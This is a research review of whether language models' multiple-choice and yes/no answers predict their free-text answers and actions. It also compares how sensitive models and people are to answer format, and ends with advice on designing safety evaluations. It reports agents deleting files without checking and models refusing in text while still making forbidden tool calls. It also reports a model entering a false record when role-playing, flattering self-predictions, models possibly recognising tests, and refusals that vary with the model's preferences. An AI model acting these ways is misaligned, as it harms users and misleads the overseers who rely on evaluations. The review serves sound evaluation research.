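Suppose a model answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It will pick A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but combining them produces no overall winner. Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the 18th century.

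Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings and tested it on held-out pairs of items. In most cases, it predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one, while gpt-oss-20b needed the equivalent of almost four.

Extra rankings can reflect confusion rather than competing values. They also appeared in questions of fact, where DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in some rankings and 41st in another. A model could be confused in the same way about what "weight deletion" involves.

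None of the four tasks concerned shutdown or oversight, and all of them used forced choices. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model uses one ranking when it picks between outcomes and another when it plays the points game. If it does, Hung's instruments could give different results even though each measures a real preference.

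## Do short answers match what models write freely and what they do?

In most of the experiments so far, models answered with a letter, a digit or a single word. But chatbots mostly write paragraphs, and AI agents also run commands. A safety evaluation that collects short answers is useful only if those answers predict what models write and do in normal use, and researchers have started to test this.

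### Political opinions with and without a list

An early check used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, ten of which had instructed the models to pick one of the four answers.

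When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to pick an option, four of their ten models never picked one. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies without a chosen option, the models stressed in 95 that they couldn't express an opinion, argued for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6. A test that fails models for agreeing with an extreme statement could therefore fail some of them for a position they take only when told to pick an option.

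The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. They still asked the models to take a clear stance, and GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". Its labels matched those of human readers for 199 of 200 texts. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing in multiple choice to mostly agreeing in free text on any statement.

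Both models looked more right-wing and more libertarian in free text. This could reflect a change of political view, but it could also reflect a tendency to agree with listed statements or to argue against a statement in an essay. Either tendency would produce reversals only from agreement to disagreement, so the apparent political shift would depend on which statements the models had agreed with in multiple choice. The prompts also differed, with the multiple-choice version including a warning that the user would lose their job if the model didn't pick an option, and the free-text version setting a writing task.

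Free-text answers weren't fully stable either. Across ten wordings of the free-text prompt, Mistral took opposite sides on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13, compared with 14 and 23 in multiple choice.

### Larger models and clearer decisions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used larger models and many more questions, and found more agreement between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. They asked models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. For multiple choice, they read the token probabilities of the options, and for open-ended answers, they had Llama 3 classify the stance. They describe the large models as relatively consistent across the two formats, although answers to related questions were usually somewhat less consistent with each other in free text.

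The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moore and colleagues measured the average distance between a model's answers, on a scale where a complete reversal between two options scores about 0.46. A model that reversed its answer on 19 of 62 questions and kept the rest unchanged would average only about 0.14 (19/62 × 0.46), while people averaged 0.29 when they answered several related questions about one topic. So a model can reverse almost a third of its answers and still look consistent on average. Individual answers matter more in a pass-or-fail test, because one reversal on a question about building a weapon could outweigh agreement on all the others.

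Huang's study of moral dilemmas, which found large biases in yes-or-no answers, also included a free-text experiment. In the revised version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, models read a dilemma with two possible courses of action and wrote in their own words what they would do. The prompt contained no scale, letters or list of answers. A judge model then recorded which course each model had chosen, or that it had not clearly committed to either.

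Judge models from two families read 23,035 responses from 21 configurations, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the response made a decision, not which course of action it chose. Swapping the order of the judge's options or renaming its labels did not reverse any verdicts.

The decisions mostly matched the models' ratings of the same dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations. They matched the averaged binary answers equally well. This suggests that the models' inconsistency comes from having to give the decision as a "yes", a "no" or a letter, rather than from having to decide.

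The overall level of support can change even when the correlation is high, and that change could move a model across a fixed pass mark. The experiment's prompt also named both courses of action, so the models had less freedom than in a real conversation, where a chatbot giving advice might suggest a compromise. For the 1% to 2% of texts without a clear commitment, Huang recommends passing the case on for review rather than forcing an answer.

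### Advice in a military crisis

Scoring free text is harder when nobody has defined the possible decisions in advance. Earlier studies of language models in war games gave them a fixed list of actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) instead asked five models to advise a president in their own words during a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan.

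They collected 20 replies in each simulation and compared every pair with an automatic measure of difference in meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores, the researchers also altered some ordinary texts on purpose:

| Change to the text | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Synonyms replace some words | 0.08 |
| Words or sentences change places | 0.17 |
| The meaning changes but the style stays | 0.37 |

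A value of 0.25 or more counted as a sign of different meaning, and all five models gave advice that differed by this standard. Rewording the prompt, even without changing its meaning, could change the advice more than repeated sampling did.

The experiment had no multiple-choice version of the crisis, so it can't show that free text made the models less consistent. A list of options might only have hidden the variation. For example, one reply might recommend talks at the United Nations and more patrols, while another recommends a hotline and reinforcements. If the options were "escalate", "hold" and "de-escalate", both replies could count as "hold", and the model would look consistent.

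A general measure of difference has the opposite weakness, because it gives no extra weight to the sentence that matters most. Two long replies could be nearly identical except that one authorises the navy to open fire. This kind of evaluation would need a judge that looks for specific decisions, as Huang's did, with categories broad enough to cover what the models propose.

### General principles and particular cases

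Models' short answers about general principles also don't always match their choices in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general yes-or-no questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then gave them concrete cases that required an A or B. For each question, they compared how often the model supported a principle in general with how often it followed that principle in the cases. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 0 means the two rates were equal and 1 means a complete reversal.

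Part of this gap could be due to chance. If a model favoured each side half the time in both versions, and each share came from ten answers, the average gap would still be about 0.18.

Some of the pairs also don't conflict. In one, the general question is whether *people* put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. The model then plays a character who chooses between a richer person and a more attractive one. The model could consistently answer that most people put attractiveness first and have its character choose the richer person.

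In another pair, the model first says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". "They" is not an option, so the model can only be neutral by picking each word half the time. As with the AI-risk dilemmas, removing the neutral option makes it hard to tell a preference from an arbitrary pick. But a model that always chose "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers would clearly be following the stereotype, and testing only its principles would not reveal that.

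*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) makes this type of comparison for ten models and ten basic values, using each model's ratings on a questionnaire and its forced choices in concrete conflicts. Across the ten values, an average of 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction between the two. If each model had moved up or down at random, the average would be about 6.2. Abstract values tended to lose priority, while established practices and the welfare of people close at hand gained it.

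Both studies changed the answer format and the content together, so neither can separate their effects. When Chetvergov and colleagues kept the situations the same, models usually chose the response they had rated higher. So the concrete details may explain more of the shift than the change from rating to choosing does. Either way, an evaluation of principles isn't enough to approve a model for uses that involve particular cases.

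### Preferences, advice and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over into tasks where they aren't asked about them. They used five frontier models from two companies and 72 possible donation recipients. Each model chose between every pair of recipients and separately ranked 36 of them in a single reply. In every model, the order based on paired choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or 0.92.

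The models then advised a user on donations in fresh conversations. Their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98 when they chose between two recipients, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when they divided $100,000 among 36 recipients. The correlation stayed high even though a list of dollar amounts is a very different format from a choice between two names.

Many models refused to give this advice at first, so the researchers made the reply begin with a statement of compliance. In a separate run without that statement, they counted how many attempts each answer took. All five models refused more often when the question involved less-preferred recipients, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. An evaluation that drops refusals would therefore lose more of its data on a model's less-preferred options.

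Preferences hardly affected how well the models worked. In a reading test, the models were told that correct answers would win money for one of the recipients. One model answered 89.5% of the questions correctly for its favourites and 88.9% for those it liked least. A second also did slightly better for its favourites, a third did worse for them, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks, such as web research and hacking challenges, preferences had no significant effect on any of the five models.

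The longer tasks give only weak evidence that there is no effect, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. They ran 16 hacking tasks five times for each of five favourite recipients, or 400 runs, and another 400 for the five least-liked. If the runs are independent and half succeed, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The research tasks had 1,325 runs per group and a margin of about 4 points. Both margins are far too wide to detect a difference of 0.6 points like the one in the reading test.

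Asking models to predict their own behaviour seems even less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations, on matters such as lying under pressure or misusing a tool. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when models were shown the exact test items. With the same items shown, predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about agents in general. If a model passes a test by answering that it would never misuse a tool, the answer mostly reflects its view of how AI assistants behave.

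### Judging a command and running it

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives two reasons why a model's answers might not match its actions: an agent runs inside software that gives it tools, and it meets situations that differ from those in a questionnaire. Neither difference is an effect of the answer format, so a comparison of answers with actions has to keep as much of the scenario the same as possible.

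In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same 328 records of agents taking risky steps. In one case, similar to the earlier folder example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. They tested nine models, most from 2024.

| Test | What the model sees | What it must do | Pass rates |
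|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | Answer whether the action is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | The full record of the agent's steps | Answer whether the steps are risky | 60% to 88% |
| Execution | The record up to the point before the risky step | Continue the task | 5% to 26% |

With a pass mark of 90%, every model would pass the knowledge test and fail the other two. The answer format can't explain the drop in scores from the knowledge test to the identification test, because both require a yes or no. The models were worse at spotting a risk among the details of a real record than in a summary that already described the action as careless.

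The remaining fall has several causes. The researchers chose records in which agents had behaved riskily, so low scores on the execution test were likely. To pass that test, an agent also needed the highest of four safety ratings from another language model. The knowledge test may have been too easy. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%.

The prompt also made a large difference. A question about risk directs a model's attention to safety, while the execution test included only an instruction to finish the task. When Tang and colleagues added safety instructions, GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9% to 54%. When the same underlying model also checked each proposed action before the agent took it, the rate reached 72%. Much of the gap therefore seems to depend on whether the set-up leads the model to assess the risk.

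*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the two versions more alike by giving three open models the same scenario and rules in both. The models either labelled a proposed action ALLOW or BLOCK, or chose the next tool call, an instruction that software carries out, such as sending a file. In the main test's 60 scenarios, the action was possible but against the rules. Qwen3 32B correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden call in 16 scenarios, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

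These figures come from the probabilities of the candidate calls, and no agent carried out the calls. Gemma's score of 60 out of 60 is also ambiguous without its choices in scenarios where the rules allow the action, because a model that always prefers the call its user's task suggests would get the same score.

Chen and colleagues then altered the models' internal activations. Changes that pushed a model's judgment strongly towards BLOCK had less than 11% as much effect on its choice of action as changes aimed directly at that choice. But putting the verdict "BLOCK" in the prompt strongly affected the choice. So a model that gives the right label in a separate test may not act on that label, although including the verdict in the prompt when it chooses may help.

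Models can judge one way and act another even when the answer format stays the same. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks models either to act as a person in a story or to judge what that person should do, with the same lettered options and the same facts in the same order. In one scenario, OLMo 3 7B consistently judged that the person should make the honest entry in a record, but entered a false figure in 20 of 32 trials when it played that person. Replacing the letters with free text wouldn't fix this, because the difference comes from the model's role.

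### Refusals that come with a tool call

An agent's reply can contain both text and a tool call, so the two can be compared directly. In *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for replies in which a model refused a harmful request in text but still attempted the forbidden action. Under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases.

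An evaluation that scores only the text would count all 266 replies as safe, while one that scores the tool calls would count only 55 as safe, even though the request, stakes and available tools are the same. The gap between the two counts is a poor safety score, though, because a model that never refuses in text has no gap even if it makes every forbidden call. The evaluator has to count the forbidden calls directly.

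Open models behave similarly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that seven models combined a refusal with a tool call at an overall rate of 33.6%. In these cases, the model had already started a search when it declined in words. A search may do little harm, but if the tool deletes files or sends messages, a refusal after the call comes too late to prevent the harm.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat with tool use on a larger scale, with 2,304 prompts and five models. In the worst case, behaviour with tools didn't match the refusal for 66% of the requests refused in chat. Access to tools changes the form of the answer and also gives the model new things to do. Experiments on the models' internal activations fit this view. In four of the five models, the signal behind refusals was weaker when the model selected an action, but restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe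 tool calls. A model's refusal rate in chat shouldn't count towards passing a safety test for an agent with tools.

### Does a multiple-choice question give away the test?

Real users rarely send multiple-choice questions, so the format might reveal to a model that it is being tested. If the model then behaves more safely than usual, passing the test is weaker evidence that it behaves safely in ordinary use. There is evidence that models can recognise tests in general. In a 2025 study described in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), Needham and colleagues had leading models distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models' AUC was about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

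Other researchers look for signs of recognition inside the model. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate test questions from ordinary messages. The tests are usually in multiple choice or another rigid layout, and the messages aren't. Devbunova therefore rewrote ordinary user messages as benchmark questions and checked how the probe classified them. She then trained another probe on tests and ordinary messages in both layouts:

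| Prompts | Classified as a test by the usual probe | Classified as a test by the probe trained on both layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user messages | 0% | 0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe clearly responded to the layout. Rewriting the messages in a formal tone without changing the layout had almost no effect.

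The second probe did much better, but it may have learned to distinguish the prompts by source, since the conversational test items all came from one collection of dialogues. Researchers use two well-known sets of harmful requests to test safety, yet neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from those sets as a test. The experiment covered only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites further evidence that conclusions about test recognition depend on the wording and layout of the prompts.

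Devbunova's results show that the layout is strongly reflected in the model's activations. They don't show that the model identifies the prompt as a test or behaves differently because of it. To find out, a researcher could give a model the same safety scenario with and without a list of options, and measure both its behaviour and how often it mentions a test. Safer behaviour with the list wouldn't prove that the model had recognised a test, because the list may include a safe option that the model wouldn't have produced without it.

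## Are models more sensitive to the answer format than people are?

People's answers also change with the form of the question, so a model that gives inconsistent answers may be no less consistent than a person. To find out, a researcher needs to measure how much people's answers change when the format changes and how much they change when the same question is repeated in the same format.

### How much people's answers move

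In *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field*, Rivera-Garrido, Ramos-Sosa and colleagues (2022) compare two answer formats using the Honduran survey that Lu and colleagues cite. They asked adults in 360 households 30 questions about menstruation and reproductive rights. About half the adults, chosen at random, answered yes or no, and the rest moved a slider from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to "yes" or "no" as Lu and colleagues did, splitting ratings of exactly 5 at random.

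The yes-or-no group said "yes" to an average of 2.3 more questions than the slider group, or roughly 63% of the questions against 55%. The slider started at 5, so people who left it there would have pulled the slider group's figure towards 50%. But this would explain the whole gap only if about 60% of the slider answers were exactly 5.

People therefore moved about 8 points towards "yes", while Lu and colleagues' models moved 14 points away from it. The sizes of these shifts are harder to compare than their directions, because the Hondurans answered for themselves on a sensitive subject, while the models played survey respondents.

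The way information is presented also affects people's choices. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing. Some read the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as a phrase, such as "likely". Everyone then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. Those who read "75%" asked for 154 pence on average, and those who read "likely" asked for 140.

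The gap grew to 23 pence when Bodenberger and Thommes kept only people who took "likely" to mean 75% to 80% and matched the groups by age and gender. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because people take "likely" to mean less than 75%, though on average they did (69%). Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the exact odds. The effect was clear at only two of the five probabilities they tested, and only 51 people saw numbers. Still, a comparison of people and models should use the same description of the risk as well as the same answer format.

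People's answers also change when the question stays the same. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009. The financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But in a separate study with no crisis in between, 109 people in Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, and a third of them changed their rating by at least two points.

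These changes largely cancel out in the average. The mean answer in the US survey rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on its four-point scale. Choices between gambles show the same pattern. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose between two lotteries in each of 91 pairs, then chose again later. In 48 of the pairs, more than 30% of people switched, yet the share of the group choosing each lottery stayed about the same.

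### Models as survey respondents

Early comparisons mostly used existing opinion surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. The models strongly favoured some letters, especially A. People tend to favour options near the top of a list, but these models favoured A even when it appeared lower down.

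The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. After this, base models gave every option almost the same probability on every question. Such a model would seem to match the US population on a question about sex, where the true split is close to even, but would be far off on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, where most people say no. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still mostly unlike people's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

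This can create false matches with particular groups. Earlier researchers found that base models' opinions were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers happened to be the most evenly spread across the options, so a model that answers at random would also resemble them.

Another early experiment tested nine models for well-known human survey biases. The models' answers often shifted in the opposite direction from people's, and they also changed in response to typos, which hardly affect human answers.

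*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports a larger test of nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers reversed the options, added or removed a middle option, introduced typos and paraphrased the questions, asking each version 25 times. All nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last instead of first. Larger models also moved towards the centre when a middle option was available.

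In more than half of the cases, the two largest models gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change. The smallest did so in fewer than 5% of cases. However, this measure reflects random variation as well as sensitivity to the change. If a model splits evenly between two answers and a change has no effect on it, two sets of 25 answers would have identical counts only about 11% of the time. The smaller models answered more randomly, so they would have scored badly even if the changes had no effect.

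Rupprecht and colleagues compared models with biases known from earlier surveys of people, but didn't test people themselves. Those biases depend on the setting, as people tend to favour the last option when someone reads the list aloud and the first when they read it themselves. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also compares models with earlier research on people. Reversing the answer scale moved the models' average answers by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, while the effects in people were generally modest. The choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but measuring it requires testing people and models in the same experiment.

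### The same changes for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, ran such an experiment. People and five open models rated how offensive a text was, or named the emotion in it. For each text and each version of the instructions, the researchers collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model. They then measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one under the original instructions, where 0 means no difference:

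| Change to the instructions | People, offensiveness | Models, offensiveness | People, emotion | Models, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trivial change, such as an added "or" | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Labels in a different order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.25 |
| Typos in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14–0.35 |
| A new set of labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 |

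Changing the label order raised the models' figures well above those for the trivial change of adding an "or", but it barely changed the human figures. This comparison between rows is more useful than comparing people with models directly, because the human figures, though higher than those for most of the models, are noisier. An added "or" can hardly have changed people's opinions, so most of the 0.31 must come from differences between two small groups of people. Each of the models' figures rests on 100 answers, which greatly reduces this noise.

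New labels affected both models and people. Li and colleagues conclude that the shifts were comparable, although the models' figures rose much more from the first row to the last. Noise in the human figures may hide part of the shift, so ten people per version are too few to tell whether models are more sensitive.

This and the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues measured in people and models on the same questions suggest that models from 2023 and 2024 were more sensitive than people to labels, order and the direction of a yes-or-no question. The evidence is less informative about current models. The studies of gambles don't show whether current models are more sensitive than people, because the people had to both choose and name a price, while the steadiest recent models only had to choose.

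### When models change too little

A respondent should ignore the order of the labels but not a change in meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios, so that the meaning changed but the text stayed similar. For example, a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners became one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners. Each of the 374 participants rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

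When the prisoner campaign scenario was reworded, people's average rating of it fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, rewording shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was at least 0.97 for the original scenarios but only about 0.5 to 0.64 for the reworded ones.

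The high correlation for the originals means less than it seems to. People rated every original scenario either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings. The reworded scenarios required finer judgments, and the models did much worse on them.

Some of the rewordings were odd, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and a model might treat them as typos, although the prompt warned that strange wording was not an error. The models are also old, and newer ones may handle such sentences better. Still, the result shows why a low sensitivity score isn't always good, since a model that ignores the wording would fail this test despite passing every test of consistency between equivalent questions.

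Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models with 132 people and found a related mismatch. They added details to moral dilemmas, for example by making the person in danger a family member. People's choices shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them. For most models, the largest shifts came from a statement of the good consequences of breaking a rule. GPT-4o mini's choices matched people's on 65% of the 20 original dilemmas, and those of a small model called OpenHermes matched on 35%. But for two of the three kinds of added detail, OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's than GPT-4o mini's were. With only 20 dilemmas, comparisons between individual models are uncertain.

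### Why the same average can hide a different judgment

Suppose researchers ask 100 people, and one model 100 times, whether a company should let its AI agent delete files without asking. On a scale from 0 to 10, the people and the model give exactly the same ratings. The researchers then ask for a yes or no:

| Rating | Share of people | Share of the model's answers | People's answer | Model's answer |
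|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | No | No |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | No | No |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | Yes | No |
| 7 | 20% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 20% | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The people and the model have the same average rating, 5.6, but 60% of the people say "yes" and only 40% of the model's answers are "yes". The people say "yes" to anything they rate above the middle of the scale, while the model's answer is "yes" only when its rating is at least 7. Researchers who used only the scale would report no difference in the averages, and those who used only the binary question would report a gap of 20 percentage points.

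Neither result is wrong. The model might have a stricter standard for "yes", or it might just be less likely to output the word. Either way, the gap matters if the company's software acts on the binary answer.

A model's average rating can also match people's average when the individual ratings differ. If half of the people answer 1 and half answer 9, their average is 5. A model that always answers 5 has the same average, even though none of the people gave that answer.

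A model can match a group's results on every question and still miss how the answers are related. Suppose half of a group says "yes" to each of two questions, the same half both times. A model that says "yes" to each question at random half the time would match both results but say "yes" to both questions only 25% of the time instead of 50%. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), earlier comparisons of models with survey data ignored these links between answers.

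### Many people, or one model many times

In that example, the 100 people are different respondents, but the 100 model answers all come from one model, so a 70% share for the model describes variation in its own answers. For people, the same share could describe two different groups. If 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, nobody switches when the researcher asks again. If every person chooses A with a probability of 70% each time, 42% of them switch (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish these two groups.

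In Schröder and colleagues' study, the ratings of the campaign for wrongfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.19 among people and 0.11 across GPT-4o mini's ten answers. Most of the human figure may reflect disagreement between people, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini is 20 times as consistent as a person.

Retests can separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. In the US survey, the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47. If we assume, for simplicity, that each answer is a stable attitude plus independent noise, 47% of the variance comes from lasting differences and 53% from changes within people. Only the changes within people are comparable with a language model's repeated answers. A language model that varied from call to call as much as one person did over two years would have a standard deviation about 73% (√0.53)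 as large as the whole group's.

Timing also complicates the comparison between people and models. A person asked the same question again after five minutes may remember the first answer and repeat it, and after two years their circumstances may have changed. Neither problem applies to a model in a fresh conversation. Bakshi and colleagues asked seven current models twice what share of a client's savings should go into stocks, and the advice differed by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average. When the only change in the prompt was the client's answer about risk, which had differed between two surveys, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. The models therefore gave similar advice when asked the same question twice, but inconsistency in the clients' own answers carried over into the advice.

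If each prompt describes a different person, as in Lu and colleagues' study, the spread of answers partly reflects those descriptions, so it doesn't measure how much the model itself varies.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare people and models fairly, both should answer the same question in the same format. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) nearly does this, using the same short scenarios, language and rating scale for both. The models received an added instruction to reply with only a number, and they saw the scale with its labels in both orders. If people see only one order, researchers can correct for the models' order bias but can't compare it with people's.

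To compare how sensitive models and people are to the format, both need to answer in at least two formats. In the example of the agent and its files, cutting the scale at 5 gives 60% support for both. Switching to yes or no lowers the model's support to 40% and leaves people's at 60%, so the model is more sensitive by 20 points. If people's support had also fallen to 40%, they would be equally sensitive, but the model would be just as inconsistent.

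The human group should also answer the same format twice, to show how much answers change when the format does not. The right baseline depends on the claim. For a claim about group averages, it is the small rise from 1.72 to 1.83 in the US survey, not the 41% of households that gave a different answer. For a claim that a model can predict a particular person's answer, the individual changes matter. Under the same simple statistical model, even a perfect measure of each person's stable attitude would correlate at only √0.47, or about 0.69, with that person's answer on a single occasion. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would blame the language model for people's own inconsistency.

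## How can an evaluation keep the format from deciding the result?

Safety evaluations usually compare a model with a pass mark rather than with people. If rewording a question can change whether the model passes, the evaluator needs to find that out before anyone relies on the result.

Suppose a company wants a language model to review its AI agents' commands before they run, such as a command to delete an old folder. The evaluator has to find out whether the model would approve unsafe commands.

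### Define the failure before asking

"Unsafe" is too vague to score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of AI systems should define a broad concept explicitly before building an instrument to measure it. People can then debate the definition separately from the test. Many evaluations skip part of this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

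The threshold rule from the folder example defines the reviewer's correct decision. The prompt sets the harm of losing needed data at nine times the benefit of the freed disk space, so the reviewer should block any command with more than a 10% risk of such a loss. The evaluator then simulates 100 servers on which the agent's command carries a 30% risk and measures the share of these commands that the reviewer approves.

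The evaluator also sets the pass mark in advance at no more than 5% approvals on average and no more than 10% in any single version of the question. Otherwise, the evaluator could try several prompts and keep the one that gives the preferred result. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, treat the choice of prompt as a research decision that usually goes undisclosed. They recommend listing all the defensible prompts and reporting how much the answers vary across them.

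### Write versions that should agree

The reviewer should answer in at least two formats, here a verdict and a percentage, each asked for in a separate question. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had models rank 140 moral statements and then sorted each ranking into nine levels of priority. The rankings and the levels led to very similar conclusions, but because the levels came from the rankings, this is weak evidence that the models would have sorted the statements the same way if asked directly. Rewording the prompt did change the results noticeably.

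The evaluator writes eight versions of the verdict format, one for each combination of question, answer labels and answer order. The question is either whether the agent should run the command or whether the company should block it. The labels are either "yes" and "no" or the letters A and B, and the two answers appear in both orders. The letter A always labels the first option, so the design can't separate a bias toward A from a bias toward the first option, but it cancels both.

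Reversing the question is especially important for models. *GYROval* describes how Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with people on 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with statements expressing a trait tended to disagree with statements expressing its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other.

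The best evidence for varying everything together comes from Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of two sets was closer to the remaining one. Each question came in 32 versions, which covered every combination of five features:

- letters or symbols as labels
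- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- "closer" or "farther"
- with or without an explanation

GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time, and in the most biased combination, it chose B 92% of the time.

Simpler fixes didn't work. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the preference for a label, but GPT-4 then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 versions, each of the two sets won half the time, as expected for sets drawn at random.

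That last result is less impressive than it sounds because a balanced design almost guarantees an even split. A preference for a letter or position helps each set equally often, and Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin flip would also produce an even split. They therefore checked the answers to simpler questions against a separate, rough measure of similarity and found that combining versions also made GPT-4 more accurate. The models they tested are now old, but small differences in prompts still affect answers in some newer work. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), 13 small models took personality tests while playing different characters. In most set-ups, equivalent rewordings and relabelings shifted the answers more than a change of character did.

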